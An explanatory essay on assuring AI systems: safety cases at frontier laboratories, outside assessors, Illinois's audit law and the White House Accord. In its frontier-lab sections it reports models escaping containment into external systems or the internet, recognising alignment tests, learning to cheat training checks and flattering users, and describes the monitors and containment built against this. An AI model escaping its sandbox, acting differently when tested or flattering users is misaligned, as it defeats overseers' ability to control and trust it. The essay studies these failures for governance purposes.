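One of the few pass marks Yorke found is an example in Boban's framework, in which reviewers must judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That might be reasonable for the style of a draft letter but would be far too low for allergies, and a single mark for the whole note would hide the difference.

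Yorke also tested how much these choices matter, using OpenAI's GPT‑4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Eight versions of the set-up, which differed in details such as the examples in the prompt, had similar accuracy, from 68.2% to 70.3%. But 24.3% of the questions did not get the same label from every version. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Counting only the questions that got the same label from every version raised the main version's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any of its answers. A supplier can improve its score in the same way by dropping the hard cases from its test set.

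Yorke's result on human review is the closest to the hospital's problem. Yorke applied the same rule to all eight versions, sending an answer to a person if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The rule flagged 41.0% of answers in one version and only 0.9% in another, which reasoned step by step before answering. So "a person reviews uncertain outputs" can describe very different amounts of checking. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because the reasoning version's score may have come from a point before the final answer. A confidence rule would be especially poor at catching a missing allergy, because a scribe's confidence score for the words it wrote needn't reflect what it left out.

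These results come from one older model and a sorting task, and Yorke did not study how well reviewers perform. The 37 documents also don't include DCB0129 or DCB0160. Those standards specify which roles approve a safety case and accept its remaining risk, which the UK documents often leave unspecified. The hospital still has to decide how many missing allergies are acceptable.

Yorke proposes a short record for each use of AI, covering the version tested, the cases excluded, the rule for human review, the person responsible for the assessment and what would trigger further action. It would also list the properties nobody had tested. A hospital could put most of this in its safety case. But the UK's public template for describing government algorithms lets a body leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf tools.

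### Bringing in an outside assessor

A hospital without the staff to question a supplier's evidence could hire someone to do so. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for such an assessor and tried it on two real systems. They define assurance as examining both a system's results and the process behind them, with the aim of improving it.

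The assessor interviews the people who commissioned, designed, built, deployed and use the system, as well as people it affects. The assessor also collects data, code and test results, and rates each stage of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. The assessor had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
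3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

For a scribe, the interviews could be the most useful part. Clinicians might admit to an outsider that they approve notes in batches at the end of the day, which the hospital couldn't learn from a supplier's accuracy figures. But they might describe the official policy instead of what they do, so the hospital would still need to audit the notes.

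The trials were small and covered two systems. One had tagged business documents at a large company, but the company had already stopped using it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Kim and colleagues interviewed 11 people who worked on or used the systems, and six outside experts. They report early signs that the procedure is usable and finds problems specific to each system, but they don't claim to have shown that it improves systems. They interviewed no applicants for housing assistance, although their own design includes affected people.

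Their scale also gives every category equal weight, which makes it easier to apply to different systems. But a hospital would care more about allergies missing from a note than about how well the scribe fits its business processes. The criteria come from earlier research and the team's experience, so two assessors with different backgrounds might set the baseline differently.

If a supplier won't share its test data or say when it changes the model, the assessor can give the lowest grade, which means there was too little access for an evaluation, and the hospital can refuse to buy. Hospitals have more bargaining power before they sign the contract, so in their July letter NHS England and the MHRA tell them to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

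## Safety cases at AI laboratories: the argument around the tests

A hospital can write down most of what an AI scribe might get wrong, because the software does one job. A laboratory that releases a general-purpose model has to consider what millions of people might do with it, and what the model might do that nobody asked for. Some of the possible harms have never happened, so the laboratory has no past cases to count. Since 2024, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have borrowed the safety case from older industries to explain why they consider a model safe enough.

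### The four parts

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, gave the idea one of its first detailed forms. They took Kelly's claim, argument and evidence, made the conditions of use a fourth part, and sketched a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account could use:

- The objectives state what must be true for the model to be safe enough. In the sketch, the chance that it causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year.
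- The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objectives. The sketch claims that the model can't do certain dangerous things, even if it tries.
- The evidence includes test results and the code that produced them, reports from outside red-teamers, and a record of which experts the company consulted.
- The scope covers the model, its safeguards and who has access, along with the point at which the developer must write a new safety case.

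Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The objective must also be about outcomes. "We used the best available tests" does not qualify, because a careful developer can still release a dangerous model.

By the 3/n rule, showing a rate of one in ten million from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Any support for that figure therefore has to come from an argument about what the model can do, who would misuse it and what would stop them. Buhl and colleagues offered their sketch as an illustration and didn't claim that it would be sound even for a near-term model.

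### From failed tests to "not capable enough"

Suppose a laboratory wants to claim that its model is not capable enough to help an amateur shut down a hospital's computer network. Its security experts decide that such an attack requires finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a well-defended system. They write 60 tasks that require this, and the model fails them all.

With no successes in 60 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 5%. But an attacker can try again for very little money, and at a success rate of 5%, 60 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. For the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts to stay below 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 attempts with no successes.

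The laboratory would do better to find out why the model fails. If the transcripts show that it always loses track of the problem after a few steps, repeating the attempt probably won't help an attacker much. This is a claim about the cause of the failures, and the score of zero doesn't establish it. The argument rests on several other assumptions too, each of which needs its own support:

| Assumption | Support it needs besides the score |
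|---|---|
| Every route to the harm includes the tested step | A search for other routes, such as tricking an employee into giving away a password |
| The tasks are no harder than the real step | A comparison with flaws that real attackers have used |
| The model did its best | Tests of a version that doesn't refuse, and further training to expose hidden ability |
| Attackers won't get much more out of it later | A forecast of better tools and prompts, with a margin for error |
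| Partial help isn't enough | Trials in which amateurs attack a mock network with and without the model |
| The model and the access rules stay the same | Control over updates, and security against theft of the model |
| A model this weak keeps the risk within the objective | An estimate of how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow |

Buhl and colleagues' sketch handles the fourth assumption with a buffer for a year of improvements in tools and prompting, and for extra training using 10% of the computing power used in the original training. Once progress exceeds either allowance, the developer needs a new safety case.

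OpenAI makes a similar allowance for uncertainty. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says the company has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold, even without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule this out. That is a sensible way to deal with an inconclusive test, though safety then depends on whether the safeguards work.

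The last assumption is the hardest to support. A laboratory can measure how a model performs on 60 tasks, but nobody has good figures for how many amateurs want to attack a hospital and would succeed with a little more help. Experts have to estimate that number, and the safety case should show their estimates.

An argument from inability also stops working once the model gains the ability. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A safety case for Astra could therefore not claim that the model lacked the ability that the imaginary laboratory tested for.

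The developer then has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the developer might claim that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring catches the users who get through, or that only trusted people have access. For harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, the developer might claim that the model's values are sound, that overseers would stop it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. The claim about what the model can access is much easier to check than the claim about its values, which is close to a claim that something is absent. Tests from outside can support that kind of claim only weakly.

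### OpenAI's pauses and guidelines

OpenAI had several reasons in 2026 to want more than test results. In July it restored limited staff access to a model it had paused over safety and alignment failures. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored use inside the company had revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. The model could work for long periods on open-ended problems, which gave it more opportunities to go wrong.

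Then an unreleased model got into external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until it had more evidence of alignment. It also began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. OpenAI did need new safety rules, although rewriting them as a model approaches the top threshold invites suspicion. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not describe those safeguards.

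A second pause, covering training and evaluation of the most capable models, ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability.

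A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in detail. The documentation has to cover three things:

- Training: staff and automated agents look for faults in the data and the scoring that could teach a model to cheat, and check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- Containment: engineers secure both the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs, and the computers around it, and red-teamers keep trying to break out.
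- Monitoring: the system must catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

After the training team writes its argument, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the whole file, and each can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company must start a plan to pause all affected training.

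These guidelines cover most of the items on the insurance manager's release form, and the dissent report improves on that form. When OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, its expert testers had doubts, but nobody had to write them down or answer them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. The company also describes controls that don't depend on the review being right. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that frontier training runs without an internet connection, that the job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

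### Who can say no at OpenAI

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards for release decisions. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

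The rule for releasing a model is weaker than the rule for training one. One senior reviewer can veto a training run, but under the 2025 framework the leadership can release a model against the advisory group's advice unless the board committee halts the release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had often asked for more information before a final review. The two delays show that the committee can refuse a release, but not that it stopped the right models.

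Everyone with a veto over training works for OpenAI, and at least two of the three named roles belong to research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under one vice president in July. Being close to research may help safety staff learn of problems earlier, but it could also make a veto harder to use if the head of safety has to block a run that their own manager wants. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each kind of risk all reported to its head of safety.

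A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to write it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they broke the company's rules as they then stood and say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI defends the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, but whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who have seen a leader of the safety cases programme lose her job may be more cautious about what they put in a dissent report.

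David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the same time. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture of hurrying from one launch to the next rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Both could be true, since a company can add a review without adding the time to do it properly.

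The three researchers had also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. In November, OpenAI announced the first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

### Anthropic's risk reports and the EU's model reports

Anthropic calls its documents risk reports. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work or otherwise act against people's interests in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It judged the risk to be very low but not zero, arguing that the models showed no consistent dangerous goals and had limited ability to do serious harm unnoticed. In February 2026 it committed to publishing such reports regularly.

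METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the pilot and a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with the later report that the risk was very low but didn't accept all the reasoning. One concern was that the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests.

A reviewer in this position has some other reason to believe the conclusion, such as its own view of what the model can do. That may be a good reason, but it isn't the one the company signed. If Anthropic reuses the argument for a more capable system, METR's own reason may no longer apply, and the argument will still contain the weak step. A reviewer that gave only a verdict of "very low risk" would hide the weak step.

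METR could publish its disagreement but couldn't stop a release, and both reviews came out after Anthropic had released the models. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each covered model. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. If there are reasonable grounds to think the justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or further training, OpenAI reassesses the risks and updates the report.

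OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception means the company doesn't have to revise a report on a model it is about to replace, although customers may keep using the old model for some time.

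OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the code, and the subsidiary's board oversees the risks. The AI Office can ask for information after a model's release, but it doesn't approve the model beforehand. The Commission can fine the company or require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

| Document or decision | Who approves it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety case for training | Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety | Any one of them |
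| OpenAI's release of a model | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, or the board committee |
| Anthropic's risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| EU model report | The company | The company before release, the Commission afterwards |

Nobody outside the company can refuse before the model is in use. UK ministers, by contrast, will have to authorise a self-driving car first.

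### What safety engineers object to

Laboratories often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. If so, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust those made for AI.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system, and maintain it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written about whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Engineers also test the engine, for instance against bird strikes, but nobody would accept "it didn't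 fail when we tested it" as the whole argument for its safety. A developer that calls a finished model safe because it found no dangerous behaviour is making roughly the same argument.

They also find mistakes in how researchers build the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. Kelly found the same fault in the safety cases he reviewed. It would allow the imaginary laboratory to conclude from 60 failed tasks alone that its system is "not capable enough".

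A third objection is about which harms count. Many frontier safety cases consider only catastrophes, which one influential proposal defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The flattery in the April 2025 update would not have met the first threshold, and probably not the second.

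Their alternative starts with a hazard log like the hospital's. The developer tries to remove each hazard, then reduces the risk, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept what remains. Their example is a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse. Refusal training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about its safety rules. Training on human preferences can also make a model more sycophantic, a side effect that would never show up in a test of weapons knowledge, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept it.

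The objection about timing is strong, and events have supported it. The behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in July appeared when staff used the model, and in September a model caused trouble before anyone had proposed releasing it. OpenAI's guidelines, published six months after the critique, apply to training and require a pause when the argument fails. They aren't a safety case for the model's whole life, but they cover much of the period that Feakins and colleagues said researchers were neglecting. Buhl and colleagues had noted in 2024 that some industries begin a safety case before development, although they used deployment as their main example.

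The comparison with engines has limits. An engineer can calculate how thickening a fan blade will affect its strength, but a developer often can't predict how changing the training data will affect a model's behavior, and has to test the model to find out. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work on frontier AI, and that AI lacks the established standards that engineers in other industries use to derive their safety requirements.

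### The Nimrod

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms what everyone already believes. The best-known British example concerns the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe.

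The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, and that a competent one would have been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

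His explanation was mostly about attitudes. The Nimrod had flown for over 30 years, so the people involved assumed it was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ supported signing off the work without reading the reports properly. The ministry's own team, which should have noticed, didn't examine the work closely enough.

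Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator for military aviation, and the government set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He based his proposals on four principles: leadership, independence, people and simplicity. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for dangers instead of trying to prove the aircraft safe. He said a risk case should be short, easy to understand and accessible to the people who need it. Its length should be in proportion to the risk, with as few supporting documents as possible. The organisation that operates the aircraft should write it in-house, because its staff know how people really use the equipment.

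The new name, "risk case", didn't catch on. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They also criticise AI researchers who propose writing risk cases alongside safety cases, since risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Still, the concern behind the name applies to laboratories, because a team that has spent months on a model and has a launch date will find it easier to collect reasons for releasing it than reasons against.

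Laboratories already follow some of this advice. They write their own safety cases, and OpenAI, through its dissent report, gives one person the job of looking for dangers. They are at greater risk of assuming that the system is safe anyway. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse earlier ones. Reuse is efficient, but after ten similar reports on models that caused no disaster, reviewers may read the eleventh as carelessly as QinetiQ read BAE's.

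### Whether an explicit argument helps

The usual defence of safety cases is that an explicit argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. For example, if a laboratory claims that every attack requires an unknown software flaw, a critic can reply that attackers could also use stolen passwords. Critics who are told only that a model passed its tests have to guess why the laboratory considers that sufficient.

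Anyone who read the Nimrod's safety case carefully could have questioned it, because its own list of hazards showed how many BAE Systems had left open. Nobody with the power to stop the process did so in time. The written argument helped mainly after the accident, when Haddon-Cave could use it to trace what each party had done. Three years after the crew died, his report held two companies and ten people accountable by criticising them by name.

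The defence is also weak when the document omits a danger, because critics have no entry to dispute. The first assumption in the hospital example, that the experts have found every route to the harm, is therefore worth writing as a separate claim, with an account of how they searched. Critics can then challenge the search even if they don't know what it missed.

Some AI researchers doubt that developers should use safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss one critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Buhl and colleagues concede that a poor safety case can pass a subjective review and that there is little empirical evidence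 that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report is the best example here of the defence working. Anthropic had set out its reasoning, so METR could accept the conclusion and still identify steps that needed more support.

METR had access, expertise and permission to publish, but it had no power to stop a company's plans. OpenAI's senior reviewers can stop OpenAI's plans, but they also work for OpenAI.

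## Independent audits of frontier developers: an opinion without a settled standard

Anthropic chose to let METR review its risk reports. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would hire one voluntarily. But nobody has yet settled what standard these outside reviewers should measure a company against.

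### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, Section 10 requires each company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The risk counts only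 if the model would contribute by helping someone make a weapon such as a biological one, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Each year the company must retain a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the required audit doesn't cover them. The auditor's report must include:

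- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework
- who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

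Section 10 does not require an officer of the developer to sign as well, whereas the EU's AI Act requires someone to sign for the provider.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published under the Act. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wants to run new tests may have to negotiate access to it. The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises, restrict their notes and stop them from keeping copies. These precautions are understandable for a company with secrets to protect, but they could make the auditor's work difficult to check later.

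Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the two state offices ask for access to the report, the developer can redact that version too. The audit provisions give the state no right to an unredacted copy, though the Act's drafters evidently thought it might sometimes obtain one, because the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests.

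Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The neighbour problem

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that while the bill was in committee, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor. Amendments then clarified who could be an auditor, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

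Under the final text, an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

Illinois doesn't license or accredit the auditors of frontier developers, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a firm is competent. The state's Act also doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls that it helped to design. New York City's rules for hiring tools do exclude any auditor who helped develop the tool.

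### Auditing a company against its own promises

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test whether each new model helps amateurs with the steps of making a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model raises their success rate by more than 20 percentage points. The developer runs the trial, finds a rise of 15 points and releases the model without extra safeguards. The auditor confirms that the trial took place, that the result was below the threshold and that the published summary is accurate.

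The developer has kept its promise. Fifteen points may be far too much help to give a would-be attacker, but the Act sets no limit.

The company therefore writes much of the standard for its own audit, and it has a reason to keep that standard vague, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to act at 20 points. The attorney general could object that such a vague framework doesn't really describe the company's approach, as the Act requires, but would have no stated minimum level of detail to cite.

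An audit of this kind would still be useful. After the sycophantic ChatGPT update, OpenAI promised to let testers' qualitative warnings block a launch. Outsiders had no good way to find out whether it did, but an auditor with access to the launch records could. A signed finding that a company had ignored its own framework would also give the attorney general a violation to pursue.

One part of Section 10 takes the auditor closer to the question of safety by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the developer announces that its model gives attackers no meaningful help, the auditor has to consider whether the developer had reasonable grounds for saying so. The auditor would then have to go beyond checking dates and signatures and examine the trial and the argument that connects 15 points to "no meaningful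 help".

### What "generally accepted" can mean

The Act requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but defines neither term. American accountants normally use the first phrase for their profession's rules on auditing financial statements, which are poorly suited to a biological weapons trial. The profession's standards for examining compliance with a law fit better, and an auditor could also make a good case for using ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard.

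Those standards cover how to conduct an engagement: accepting it, planning it, gathering evidence and reporting a conclusion. An auditor can follow them today. But they don't supply the criteria, for which the auditor has only Section 10 and the developer's framework. Some of the section's requirements would work much better as criteria than others:

| Requirement | Would two competent auditors agree? |
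|---|---|
| Publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification | Nearly always, since they can check the dates |
| Follow the framework | Only as far as the developer made specific commitments |
| Describe the approach to reviewing safeguards before release | That a description exists, but perhaps not on how much detail it needs |
| Describe the approach to incorporating standards and best practices | Not easily, while standards for frontier AI are unsettled |
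| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Only if they agree on the risk, or on what the company could reasonably believe |

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations". The objection is fair for the last row but wrong for the first. Lawmakers could have limited the audit to checks such as publication dates, but it would then have resembled New York City's bias audit, which produces a reliable figure but doesn't determine whether the tool is acceptable.

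The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance. A signature "certifying the results" suggests reasonable assurance, the stronger kind, but two audit firms could choose differently. Nor does the Act specify what happens if an auditor declines to give an opinion because they find the framework too vague to judge.

The first audits will probably cover little in any case, because the duties to have a framework and to retain an auditor begin at the same time. An auditor who starts work in January 2028 will have only a few weeks of required conduct to examine.

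### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose most of the same duties as Illinois's law, but they don't require an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
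| Revenue threshold for large developers | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Time allowed for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

California and New York rely mainly on developers' own disclosures, and on employees or incidents to reveal the rest. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can truthfully answer that none did.

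The Illinois audits may help the other two states. A developer will probably use much the same framework in all three, and a published finding that it ignored its framework would interest regulators in California as much as in Illinois.

Illinois will let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act if the state has designated the federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits as equivalent. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. The administration's alternative so far is a voluntary agreement, which wouldn't meet Illinois's condition.

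### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the Accord asks for:

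1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. They should also prevent models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that problems get fixed.

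The Accord's signatories accept that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Unlike the Illinois law, the Accord was personally signed by some of the most senior people in the industry. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum to answer to. The closest candidate is the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It can draw attention, but the companies' pledges to it remain voluntary. The pledges might still have legal effects elsewhere. State attorneys general are already suing OpenAI over its assurances about testing, and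 a company that advertised an independent audit and never got one could face a similar complaint.

In early December the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
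- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The other deadlines are also in an odd order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor could spend that month advising on the standards, but would then be assessing the company against rules the auditor had helped write.

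Under the Accord, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its monitoring to catch 90% of attempts to use a model for hacking, and it does. If there are 1,000 attempts a month, 100 get through, yet an auditor who checks only whether controls operate as intended has no reason to object. Accountants would also ask whether the control's design was suitable for its purpose.

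Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business and keep out competitors. Her criticism is still correct for the wording quoted in news reports, because "auditor or evaluator" could mean an accountancy firm that has never tried to make a model misbehave, or red-teamers who have never audited a company's controls. Desai argues that the work needs both kinds of expertise.

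### Four levels of audit

An audit based on a week of reading a company's documents deserves less trust than one that examines its systems for months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell which kind of audit they are reading about. The levels differ in what the auditor can see, how much the auditor has to rely on what the company says, and how much of the company the audit covers.

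| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
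| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

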